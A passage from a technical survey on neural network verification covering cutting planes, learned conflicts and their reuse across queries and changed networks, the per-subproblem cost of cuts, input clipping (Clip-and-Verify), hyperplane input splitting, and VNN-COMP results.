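Zhou and colleagues make two criticisms of verifiers that use clauses. The first is that a clause cannot tighten the bound of a subproblem that has not split the clause's neurons. This is true at the root of the running example. The second is that a SAT solver handles only Boolean variables, so it cannot use bound propagation to strengthen the conflicts it learns. They conclude that these conflicts are often unhelpful, except in a different search tree.

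Their conclusion is correct for plain conflicts because, as shown above, a solver that includes every decision in the conflict repeats an ordinary depth-first search until it restarts. But a verifier can shorten the conflict before passing it to the SAT solver. Planet did so in 2017, and PICID extracts a shorter conflict from a proof it already has. The criticism therefore applies only to particular verifiers. NeuralSAT fits it most closely, and it gets its different search trees from restarts.

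The experiments are consistent with this view but do not settle it. NeuralSAT's restarts helped a great deal, but perhaps partly because they changed the order of splits. PICID clearly outperformed Marabou, but it differs from Marabou in more than the clauses. None of these experiments compares the same conflicts as clauses and as cuts in one verifier.

A verifier can use both cuts and clauses. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as future work, translating a SAT solver's conflicts into cuts. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a design that keeps both. One store holds linear lemmas that tighten the relaxation in every subproblem, each with a certificate checkable in exact arithmetic. Another holds clauses derived from Farkas certificates. Each certificate records the phases it assumes and shows that they and the network's constraints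 have no common solution, so the clause rules out that combination of phases. The design can also merge bounds proved in two branches into a lemma for their parent.

Gokavarapu proves that the design is sound but only outlines how to test it on the competition's benchmarks and reports no results. The nearest evidence is the earlier integer programming result that SCIP ran faster when it kept both kinds of learned constraint.

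## Where a cut remains valid

Every cut follows from certain facts, which may include the weights of some layers, the input region, the bounds l and u, the phases fixed by the search, and the assumption that f < 0. The cut remains valid in any other problem where the same facts hold. If any of them fails, the verifier needs a new proof of the cut before reusing it.

Each cut in the table below holds in the subproblem that produced it and in that subproblem's descendants. "No" means that the cut is not guaranteed to hold, although it may.

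| Source of the cut | Rest of the tree | Another output label | Smaller input region | Larger input region | Changed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron geometry, with root bounds | yes | yes | yes | no | if the layers behind it are unchanged |
| MILP solver at the root | yes | yes | yes | no | if the layers behind it are unchanged |
| Phases that no input produces together | yes | yes | yes | no | if the layers behind it are unchanged |
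| Bounds tightened by a split | no | below the same split | below the same split | no | below the same split, if the layers behind it are unchanged |
| Verified subproblem (learned cut) | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The first four rows cover cuts that the verifier derived without assuming that the output is undesired (f < 0). If the verifier used that assumption to tighten l and u, a cut derived from those bounds depends on the property, as a learned cut does.

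### Cuts that hold only below a split

Cuts derived at the root hold throughout the tree because each subproblem only adds conditions to the root problem. A cut that relies on one of those added conditions may be invalid in subproblems that lack it.

Suppose the running example has another neuron c with input y_a − 1. At the root, this input ranges from −1 to 1. In the branch where a is inactive, y_a is 0, so the input is always −1 and the verifier may add y_c ≤ 0. This cut is invalid in the branch where a is active, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y_a = 2 and y_c = 1.

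The verifier can extend the cut to the whole tree by adding the literal that the cut relies on, as Venus does with dependencies. Since y_c is never more than 1, the resulting inequality y_c ≤ z_a holds in both phases of a. It still reduces to y_c ≤ 0 once the search fixes a as inactive, but it no longer tightens the relaxation because the four ReLU inequalities for a and c already imply it.

Tightened bounds can also make strengthening unsound. Let the output be f = 0.5 − y_c, and suppose the verifier has proved that "a inactive, b active" is a conflict. If it drops "a inactive" but keeps the upper bound of −1 on c's input, the lower bound on f stays at 0.5, and "b active" appears to be a conflict by itself. But b is active at the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9, where y_c = 0.9 and f = −0.4. When a verifier drops a literal, it must also drop every bound and cut that relied on it.

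### Other trees and other labels

Zhou and colleagues describe learned cuts as globally valid, meaning that the cuts hold in every subproblem of every search tree for a given property and input region. The trees in multi-tree search can therefore share them.

Learned cuts depend on the specification, so they do not carry over to another rival label. In the running example, suppose a second label has the margin

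f′ = 1.5 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = −1, neuron a is inactive and b outputs 1.9. The first margin is 0.6, but the second is −0.4, so this point is a counterexample, which the learned cut z_a ≥ 1 would remove.

If a verifier instead checks all rival labels in one query, an input counts as a counterexample when any rival label scores higher than the correct one. A conflict from that query holds for each rival label, but it is harder to prove because the subproblem must be safe for all of them.

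### A valid cut may change nothing

A cut raises the exact minimum of a relaxation only if it removes every point where the relaxation attains that minimum. In the running example, the root relaxation attains −0.5 at x₁ = 1 with any x₂, where

z_a = (3 + x₂)/4 and z_b = (3 − x₂)/4.

The cut z_a ≥ 1 leaves the point with x₂ = 1 feasible, and z_b ≥ 1 leaves the point with x₂ = −1 feasible, so the bound rises only when the verifier adds both cuts.

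This also limits the value of sharing solver cuts between labels. Zhang and colleagues start a separate solver for each label. A cut from one label's program is valid for the others if the solver derived it only from the network's constraints. But the solver generated the cut to remove a fractional optimum for the first label, and the optimum for another label may lie elsewhere.

### Query refinement

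Many tasks require a sequence of similar queries about one network. Elsaleh and colleagues worked out when a conflict from one query remains valid in another. They define a query as the question of whether any input in a region X produces an output in a set Y of undesired outputs.

A query q₂ is a refinement of q₁ if:

- both concern the same network
- X₂ is contained in X₁
- Y₂ is contained in Y₁

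By their monotonicity lemma, a set of literals that is a conflict for q₁ is also a conflict for every refinement q₂ of q₁. To prove it, suppose that some input x satisfies the literals and is a counterexample for q₂. Then x is in X₂ and therefore in X₁, and its output is in Y₂ and therefore in Y₁. Because the network is the same, each neuron has the same phase for x in both queries. So x satisfies the literals and is a counterexample for q₁, which contradicts the assumption that the literals are a conflict for q₁.

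The same argument covers any cut that keeps all of q₁'s counterexamples. The verifier can use the conflict as a clause or a learned cut, although Elsaleh and colleagues tested only clauses. If a neuron in the cut is stable in the smaller region, its phase variable is constant there.

The condition on Y allows some changes to the property. If we raise the constant in the running example from 2.5 to 3, fewer outputs are negative and all the learned cuts remain valid. Lowering it to 1.5 enlarges the set of undesired outputs, so z_a ≥ 1 becomes unsound, as the background section showed.

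### Why the input region must not grow

Suppose a verifier has proved the property in the running example for inputs between −1 and 1, and the next query allows inputs between −1.5 and 1.5. The property is false on this larger range because at x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 0, both hidden neurons output 1.5 and f = −0.5.

The three verified leaves of the old search gave the cuts z_a ≥ 1, z_a − z_b ≤ 0 and z_a + z_b ≤ 1. Together, the first two require both neurons to be active, but the third forbids it. If the verifier kept all three cuts, the new program would have no solutions, and the verifier would wrongly report that the property holds.

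The first cut is unsound even on its own. At x₁ = 1.4, x₂ = −1.5, neuron a is inactive, neuron b outputs 2.9, and f = −0.4. The lemma's proof fails here because this input lies outside the old region. Geometric cuts also fail, since y_a + y_b reaches 3 at the first counterexample. The original ReLU inequality y_a ≤ 2z_a fails as well, because y_a can now be as large as 3.

The verifier can still use old conflicts as candidates and try to prove them again. With inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the branch where a is inactive, so one bound computation restores the cut z_a ≥ 1.

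Reusing a cut from the larger region in the smaller one is sound but may not help. Between −1.5 and 1.5, the only combination of phases without a counterexample is the one where a and b are both inactive. The cut that excludes it, z_a + z_b ≥ 1, remains valid between −1 and 1. But the root optima there have z_a + z_b = 1.5, so the cut removes none of them.

If the verifier proves a query, all its refinements also hold and need no search. Conflicts are therefore worth passing on only from queries that ended in a counterexample or a timeout. By then, the verifier may have settled large parts of the tree or very little of it.

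### A pool of conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou. A shared pool stores the conflicts from each query, and each new query comes with a list of the earlier queries it refines. The verifier loads the conflicts from those queries into a fresh copy of the SAT solver CaDiCaL and processes each subproblem as follows:

1. Marabou tightens the neuron bounds. If it finds a counterexample, the search ends.
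2. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, Marabou adds the decisions on the path to the pool as a conflict, unless this query has already recorded a subset of them.
3. Otherwise, it passes all the phases known so far to the SAT solver, including those that follow from the bounds.
4. If these phases contradict the stored conflicts, Marabou discards the subproblem. If they imply further phases, it fixes those neurons too.
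5. If the subproblem is still open, Marabou splits another neuron.

Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the conflicts to future work, although shorter conflicts would apply in more places. A full conflict has no effect elsewhere in its own tree, but it can help the next query even if that query splits neurons in the same order. For example, suppose the earlier search refuted both "a active, b inactive" and "a active, b active". When the next search reaches "a active", the SAT solver can combine the two clauses and discard the subproblem before splitting b.

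### Results on three tasks

The first task is to find how far an image can change before the network's answer changes. The verifier finds this radius to within 0.001 by a form of binary search. Each query reuses conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. The tests used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a small fully connected network.

In the second task, the verifier starts with a time limit of 5 seconds. If it runs out of time on an input region, it halves the region along its widest dimension and tries each half with 1.5 times the previous limit. Both halves inherit the parent's conflicts. The queries came from training a certificate that a neural controller docks a spacecraft safely. The results cover the 491 of 680 queries that needed splitting.

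The third task explains a prediction by finding a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever values the other pixels take. The set must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it is enough. The verifier starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free groups of them. If it cannot free a whole group, it tries part of the group, which gives a smaller input region and allows reuse. If it frees a group, those pixels stay free while it tries others, so the new region is not contained in the old one.

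| Task and measure | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Uses of inherited conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius: average time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Robustness radius: images solved | 160 | 185 | | |
| Input splitting: average time | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Input splitting: queries solved | 489 | 491 | | |
| Explanations: average number of pixels | 848.52 | 844.21 | 92.14 | 2.30 |

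The last two columns are averages per task. A "use" is either a discarded subproblem or a phase that the SAT solver fixed.

The speedups are 1.35 times for the radius and 1.92 times for input splitting. The second figure leaves out 189 easy queries, but each took at most 5 seconds, so including them would only lower it to about 1.88.

It is surprising that fewer than two uses per query could halve the time. A single use near the root can remove a large part of the tree, but some of the speedup may come from Marabou keeping the encoded network between queries instead of rebuilding it. Elsaleh and colleagues added this change and do not say whether the version without reuse also had it.

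Reusing conflicts helped least with explanations. Only 70 of the 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse, and the figures in the table cover only those 70. On these, reuse made the explanations about 0.5 per cent smaller. It gave no advantage for the first 20 seconds, and the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead because it did not have to record conflicts. After that, the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner.

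### Old trees as guides for a changed network

When the weights change, the same input can put neurons in different phases and produce a different output, so the monotonicity lemma no longer applies. Suppose retraining changes the output of the running example to

f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − 1.5·ReLU(b).

At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = −1, neuron a is inactive and f = −0.35, so the old cut z_a ≥ 1 is unsound. The cut y_a + y_b ≤ 2 is still valid because the hidden layer has not changed.

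A verifier can reuse the old search tree even when it cannot reuse the conflicts. IVAN, the verifier in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023), starts the new search from the leaves of the old tree. It computes a new bound at every leaf and splits any leaf it cannot prove. This is sound for any network with the same neurons, because the leaves together cover all combinations of phases. Starting from the leaves avoids computing bounds at the internal nodes, which make up nearly half of a binary tree.

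Reusing the tree unchanged also repeats its bad splits. IVAN therefore removes splits that barely improved the old bounds and keeps the subtree below only one of each one's two children. It also favours neurons whose splits worked well before. In the best case, it pruned a tree of 345 nodes to 28 and reduced the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers after rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. The full method was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as a new search on the 16-bit networks, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast on the 8-bit networks, whose weights differ more from the originals. On one 8-bit network, reusing the tree without pruning it ran at 0.75 times the speed of a new search. The baseline solved a linear program for each subproblem, so these figures may not hold for verifiers that use bound propagation on a GPU.

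They also prove how much the last layer can change before the old tree stops being sufficient. In the running example, every leaf has a lower bound of 0.5, and the vector of hidden outputs has length at most 2. Changing the output weights by a vector of length δ changes f by at most 2δ, so every leaf stays verified if δ ≤ 0.25. The same calculation on a single leaf would show that its conflict still holds, so a verifier could keep the conflict as a fact after a small enough change.

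*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a method that uses the old tree to find the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. On 1,445 problems from 15 networks, Olive was clearly better than earlier methods where a counterexample existed, but only matched IVAN where the property held. One would expect this, because a proof has to cover every leaf regardless of order.

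Reusing the tree also works for a fixed network when the input region changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the leaves from one explanation query and starts the next query from them. The region may shrink or grow because the verifier computes new bounds, whereas learned conflicts cannot be reused when the region grows.

A third approach tests old deductions before reusing them. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) retraces the old search on a network with slightly different weights and checks whether each inference still holds.

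### Conflicts that survive a change of network

Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse conflicts as facts across networks in the special case where the networks have a known relationship. Their verifier first merges neurons to make a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. Outputs above some threshold are undesired, so if the smaller network is safe, the original is too. If the smaller network has a counterexample that does not hold for the original, the verifier splits one merged neuron and tries again.

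Suppose a merged neuron v is split into v₁ and v₂, and raising any of these neurons can only raise the output. If "v active" was a conflict before the split, then "v₁ active, v₂ active" is a conflict after it. Any counterexample for the new network is also one for the old network, whose output is at least as high. If v₁ and v₂ are both active on that counterexample, then v is active too, which the old conflict rules out. This holds because each of v's incoming weights is the larger of the corresponding weights of v₁ and v₂, and the previous layer's outputs are non-negative.

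The input to v is at least as large as the input to either v₁ or v₂. When the conflict contains no other literals, the same argument shows that "v₁ active" is a conflict on its own, and so is "v₂ active", so the published rule is weaker than necessary in this case.

When the search has fixed other phases, the verifier may use the rule only if two conditions hold. Both searches must have made the same splits in the neuron's own layer and all earlier layers. In the later layers, the search must have fixed every neuron that raises the output as active and every neuron that lowers it as inactive.

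Elboher and colleagues tested the merging procedure with and without conflict reuse on 1,080 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. With a two-hour limit, reuse reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5 per cent. The procedure was faster with reuse on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. Recording and applying the conflicts took an average of 82 of the 885 seconds per query.

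## What cuts cost per subproblem and when they pay

A valid cut can still slow a verifier down. Every bounding pass processes every cut, including those that have no effect in the current subproblem, and finding the cuts also takes time. Cuts save time overall only if they remove enough subproblems to make up for this added time.

### Where the time goes

The verifier bounds a subproblem by running a backward pass through the layers at every step of the optimisation. Most of the work in a pass without cuts is multiplication by the layers' weights. Cuts add the products βᵀH, βᵀG and βᵀQ to each pass, and computing the gradient for β requires products of the same size.

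In a network with few inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the connection between the hidden layers has 1 million weights, so a pass takes about 1 million multiplications per subproblem. For this network, a list of 1,683 cuts, the average number CPLEX supplied for the hard oval21 properties, would give H, G and Q about 10 million entries in total, although a program that skips zeros does less work. Learned cuts require much less work because they contain only phase variables. A list of 150 with ten literals each has 1,500 nonzero entries, all in Q.

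The same number of cuts slows each subproblem proportionally less in a wide network than in a narrow one, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, while each cut adds at most three entries per neuron.

All subproblems share the three matrices, but each one needs its own multiplier for every cut. With 1,683 cuts and a batch of 1,024 subproblems, that makes about 1.7 million multipliers. The multipliers, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each multiplier take up about 28 megabytes in single precision, which is little for a modern GPU. If each subproblem also had its own version of the matrices, with the 10 million entries given above, the matrices would take up about 41 gigabytes across the batch. The backward pass of Zhou and colleagues avoids this by handling split neurons without rewriting the cuts,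 which is a strong practical reason to use it.

Other work does not recur at every step. The verifier starts CPLEX once for each rival label and runs multi-tree search once, before the main search. Each attempt to shorten a conflict takes another bound computation, even if it fails. If the verifier proves half of the children in a batch and tries once to shorten each of their conflicts, it does about 50 per cent more bounding work on that batch.

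### Time per branch on oval20

Dividing the average time by the average number of branches gives a rough estimate of the time per branch. The table shows this estimate for four methods on the Base network of oval20, whose results appeared in the section on solver cuts.

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, no cuts | 118 s | 208,018 | 0.57 ms |
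| Bound propagation with solver cuts | 4.07 s | 2,581 | 1.6 ms |
| Single-neuron cuts, active set | 382 s | about 12,000 | 32 ms |
| Gurobi with good neuron bounds | 336 s | about 8,500 | 40 ms |

With solver cuts, there were 81 times fewer branches than in β-CROWN, but each took 2.8 times as long. The active-set method needed 17 times fewer branches than β-CROWN, but each took 56 times as long. It did beat an older GPU method, which spent about 4 ms on each branch.

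These times per branch are rough, and the estimate of 2.8 is probably too high. The 4.07 seconds include the time to start the verifier and compute the first bounds. On the Deep network, β-CROWN averaged 5.69 seconds for only 41 branches, so nearly all of that time must have gone on start-up. If start-up took 3 of the 4.07 seconds on Base, a branch with cuts would take only 0.4 ms, less than one without them. Small searches also tend to use a GPU less efficiently because they may not fill its batches.

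β-CROWN would also have needed more branches to finish the three properties on which it timed out, so the factor of 81 is probably too low. Both errors make the cuts look worse than they were. The active-set figures also come from earlier published experiments on different hardware, but a difference in hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of 56.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a search without cuts visits n subproblems and spends time t on each. With cuts, it visits r times fewer subproblems, each takes s times as long, and the verifier pays an extra fixed cost F. Cuts save time when

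F + (s/r)·n·t < n·t.

If r is greater than s, this is the same as

n·t > F / (1 − s/r).

So the cuts must reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they slow each one down, and the original search must be long enough to recover the fixed cost. If r is at most s, cuts never save time, however long the search. For a fixed cost of 5 seconds and the slowdown of 2.8 estimated above, the rule gives:

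| Factor by which cuts reduce subproblems | Cuts save time if the search without them takes |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 4 | more than 16.7 s |
| 10 | more than 6.9 s |
| 81 | more than 5.2 s |

Cuts that end every branch of the search two levels earlier reduce the number of subproblems by a factor of four, which more than offsets a 2.8-fold slowdown per subproblem.

With a time limit, the goal is to finish before it expires. If the limit is 200 seconds and cuts reduce the number of subproblems tenfold, then with the overheads above the verifier can solve problems that would take up to about 700 seconds without cuts. If the cuts are weak, it may time out on a problem it would have solved just inside the limit without them. Since r is unknown in advance, the verifier has to use other information, such as the size of the network, to decide whether to add cuts.

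### What BICCOS adds to the running time

Zhou and colleagues report that multi-tree search adds about 2 to 10 seconds on their benchmarks. Shortening conflicts adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard instances, which run for a few hundred iterations of branch-and-bound. They write that shortening happens in every iteration, but their published settings restrict it to the first 40. If all of the added time fell in those 40 iterations, shortening would take between 0.08 and 0.5 seconds per iteration.

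On the MNIST network, BICCOS verified all 153 images that had no known counterexample, both with and without multi-tree search, so the two average times cover the same images. Multi-tree search added fixed overhead without any benefit on this network. The average time rose from 5.61 to 8.86 seconds, and the number of subproblems on the images that needed branching rose slightly, from 3,331 to 3,543.

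Cuts need not add any time to an instance that bound propagation proves at the root, because the verifier can stop before it looks for them. The instances that slow down are those that need a little branching. If ordinary branching takes 3 seconds, a multi-tree search of 2 to 10 seconds can't save much and may multiply the total time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very easy instances may take longer, but they call the increase negligible for instances that finish within a few seconds. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own range for multi-tree search.

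Short time limits create a similar problem, because the verifier may run out of time before the cuts have removed enough subproblems. The limits in the 2026 competition vary widely. The total times that Ladner and colleagues list for each benchmark imply average limits of 20 seconds for safenlp, a set of small sentence classifiers, about 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, and 360 seconds for the six classifiers trained to make robustness provable. An overhead of 5 to 30 seconds, the sum of the two BICCOS ranges, could use up the entire 20-second limit but would take less than a tenth of the 360-second limit.

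The competition's scoring favours methods that add a fixed amount of time to every instance but help a lot on hard ones. Any correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points, so a verifier that takes 10 extra seconds on each easy instance loses no points if it still finishes in time. Those seconds would matter more to someone who has to verify thousands of easy properties.

### Keeping the list short

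A verifier can delete any cut without making its answers unsound, so the only question is whether the cut will still be useful. Two tests identify learned cuts that it can delete at no loss:

- **A shorter conflict covers the cut.** Once the list contains z_b ≥ 1, from the conflict "b inactive", the cut z_a − z_b ≤ 0 from "a active, b inactive" is redundant.
- **Every open subproblem contradicts one of the cut's literals.** The cut then has no further effect in that tree, although it may still help in another one.

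A multiplier of zero is weaker evidence, because a cut that contributes nothing to the current bound may still matter after further splits or together with another cut. In the running example, z_a ≥ 1 and z_b ≥ 1 together prove the property, but neither raises the root bound alone. A verifier that tested them separately and kept only cuts that raised that bound would discard both.

BICCOS keeps its list of cuts short mainly by adding few. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, the base version visited an average of 18,614 subproblems on the harder images and generated 169 cuts. About half the nodes of a binary tree are leaves, so fewer than 2 per cent of the verified subproblems led to a cut.

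The automatic version's cut lists can be much longer because it may also use solver cuts. On oval21, they averaged 5,718 cuts, compared with 148 for the base version. The automatic version verified 26 instances instead of 22, but the average time rose from 19 to 60 seconds. The extra instances were probably harder, so the longer lists do not account for all of the increase.

### Using constraints to shrink the input region

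Cuts in their usual form tighten the final bound on f but not the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons. Those bounds determine the size of every triangle, so recomputing them in each subproblem would tighten the whole relaxation, but a network has far more hidden neurons to bound than outputs. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers therefore usually compute l and u once at the start and keep them throughout the search.

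Their method obtains better values without another full pass. When bound propagation computes l and u for a neuron with input v, it first produces two linear functions of the network's input x, one below v and one above it, which the verifier can store. If the search later fixes the neuron as active, then v ≥ 0, so the upper function must be non-negative. If the search fixes it as inactive, then v ≤ 0, so the lower function must be non-positive. Either case gives a linear constraint on x.

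The bound on the output gives another constraint. Suppose the verifier knows that f(x) ≥ p(x), where p is linear. Every input with p(x) ≥ 0 is then safe, so the verifier needs to examine only those with p(x) ≤ 0. Like a learned cut, this constraint keeps all counterexamples but may remove safe inputs.

Clip-and-Verify has two ways to use these constraints. **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the box of inputs. For a constraint c + Σ gᵢxᵢ ≤ 0 and an input xᵢ with a positive coefficient, the loosest case is the one in which all the other terms take their smallest values. Therefore

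xᵢ ≤ ( −c − Σ_{j ≠ i} min gⱼxⱼ ) / gᵢ,

where each minimum is over the current interval of xⱼ. A negative coefficient gives a lower limit instead. One constraint takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear functions over the smaller box, which updates l and u for every neuron.

In the running example, the root bound came from f ≥ 0.5 − x₁. All inputs with x₁ ≤ 0.5 are therefore safe, and relaxed clipping leaves only x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Both a and b now range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle becomes y ≤ 0.8v + 0.4. A second bounding pass gives

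f ≥ 2.5 − 0.8·(a + b) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1.

This proves the property with two passes and no split.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues give the example of a larger network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Recomputing all the neuron bounds by propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored functions over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

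### Bounding a neuron under the constraint itself

A box cannot represent a diagonal boundary. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 shrinks both ranges to between 0 and 1. Over that smaller box, a neuron's input x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 still ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the box bounds leave the neuron unstable. But the constraint implies that the input is at least 0.5, so the neuron is always active.

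**Complete clipping** finds this bound by giving the constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0, as in the section on bound propagation. In this example, the lower bound is the minimum over the original box of

(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + β·(1 − x₁ − x₂),

which equals −2·|1 − β| − 0.5 + β. Its maximum is 0.5, at β = 1. In general, the bound is a concave function of β made of straight pieces, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero. The algorithm sorts these points and stops where the slope changes from positive to negative. For n inputs this takes time proportional to n log n, and the result is exact for one constraint. The same calculation solves the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with the most valuable divisible goods.

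With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time and holds the others fixed. This can stop short of the best bound. An example is the lower bound on x₁ from the background section, where a and b are both active. With the multipliers β_a and β_b, it is

−|1 − β_a − β_b| − |β_a − β_b|.

Starting from zero, no change to either multiplier alone raises the bound above −1. Setting both to 1/2 gives 0, the exact minimum.

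Such losses seem to be small in practice. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared the algorithm with Gurobi, which they limited to ten iterations per linear program. Complete clipping had a higher mean error than Gurobi (0.00085 versus 0.0007), but a round took 0.0028 seconds rather than 2.47 seconds.

Complete clipping has to treat each neuron separately, so on large networks the verifier applies it only to the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the final bound. The others still benefit from the smaller box.

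### A 96 per cent reduction in subproblems

The largest reduction was on lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers. Verifiers often split the input box instead of the ReLU phases when a problem has few inputs, and the verifier did so on all three benchmarks below. The relaxed version splits a box and then clips both halves with the constraint from their parent. The complete version uses both kinds of clipping. Times are totals over the verified instances.

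| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 15.8 µs |
| acasxu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs |
| acasxu | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 µs |
| acasxu | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
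| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the total time by only 27 per cent. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, which used different hardware, so comparing the two versions of clipping is safer. Going from relaxed to complete clipping on lsnc reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 12.4, but each one took 10.7 times as long, so the total time fell slightly. On acasxu, the same change reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 1.7, but each one took 1.9 times as long, so the total time rose slightly. On nn4sys, it removed only 7 per cent of the subproblems and more than doubled the total time. Both versions verified the same number of instances on every benchmark.

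Complete clipping helped much more on three very hard problems about controllers for a cart-pole system and for flying vehicles. Without clipping, the verifier failed to solve any of the three within three days. On one quadrotor problem, relaxed clipping took 209,504 seconds and 2.6 billion subproblems, while complete clipping took 78,818 seconds and 1.1 billion subproblems, with slightly less time per subproblem. On a version of this problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours.

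### Clipping together with cuts

Clipping also works when the verifier splits ReLU phases. The next table shows how many instances were verified with each combination on the same hardware. The oval21 row covers the 30 instances from the 2022 competition, and each of the other rows covers 200.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 84 | 96 | 86 | 96 |
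| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 94 | 102 | 98 | 103 |
| oval21 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |

BICCOS helped more than clipping on the smaller networks, but less on the two benchmarks with large networks. On those two, combining the methods gained more than the sum of their separate gains. On cifar100-2024, BICCOS alone added two instances, clipping alone added seven, and both together added twelve. The extra gain is plausible because tighter neuron bounds also strengthen the relaxation to which the cuts apply.

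On the two benchmarks with large networks, BICCOS alone verified two and three more instances than β-CROWN, compared with six and five more in its original paper. It was also slightly slower, taking 8.75 seconds against β-CROWN's 8.15 on one benchmark and 9.73 against 8.65 on the other. The large time difference on tinyimagenet-2024, which the number of subproblems could not explain, no longer appears.

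Another advantage of clipping is that it needs only linear bounds, not ReLU phases. On a small vision transformer, whose layers include functions other than ReLU, it raised the share of verified instances from 59 to 61 per cent and halved the average time.

### Splitting the input along a neuron's boundary

A verifier can also use linear constraints on the input to split the input region. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, divide the region along the boundary between a neuron's two phases instead of halving the range of one input. The "cuts" in the title are these splits, not inequalities that hold for every counterexample.

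They illustrate the method with the network x + ReLU(y − x), where x and y lie between 0 and 1. Its output is the larger of x and y, so it never exceeds 1. Halving the range of x does not prove this bound, because a box that touches x = y = 1 still contains points on both sides of the line y = x, and the relaxation allows an output slightly above 1. Splitting along y = x makes the neuron linear on each side and needs only two subproblems.

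The method obtains the splitting line from the linear bounds on the neuron's input. In deeper layers, the lower and upper functions differ, so there may be three subproblems: one where the lower function is non-negative and the neuron is active, one where the upper function is non-positive and the neuron is inactive, and one in between where the phase remains open. For each subproblem, the verifier:

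1. rotates the input coordinates so that one of them follows the splitting direction
2. uses a linear programming solver to find the range of each new coordinate
3. computes neuron bounds in the new coordinates
4. computes them again in the old coordinates, keeping the best bounds found so far

The second computation matters because the rotated box may contain points outside the original region. In the example, the upper bound on the output is 1.5 in the rotated coordinates and falls to 1 only after the verifier returns to the original coordinates.

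Hjort and Rezine compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits one input at a time, on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5 per cent of the instances. On one instance, DCut verified 64 subproblems and ReluVal about 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.6 per cent, which they attribute to the time spent solving linear programs. Each program is small, since it contains only the network's five inputs and the constraints from earlier splits, but solving them for every subproblem still took more time than the better splits saved.

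DCut finished about 91 per cent of the instances in under 10 seconds, with an average of 0.69 seconds, so there was little time to save on most of them. Hjort and Rezine suggest reserving DCut for properties that depend on strong relations between inputs. They did not compare it with a current GPU verifier. Complete clipping extracts similar information from neuron bounds by sorting instead of calling a solver, but it does not change where the verifier splits.

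### What the leading verifiers use

Cuts are part of the most successful verifier but are not standard among its competitors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which includes Clip-and-Verify. It won again in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. The teams' own descriptions of the leading four list these methods:

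| Place in 2026 | Verifier | Cuts or learned conflicts | Other main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | general cuts and BICCOS | bound propagation, branching, MILP for small networks |
| 2 | vibecheck | none mentioned | bound propagation, several set-based methods, MILP, GPU branching |
| 3 | PyRAT | none mentioned | set-based bounds, splitting of inputs or ReLUs |
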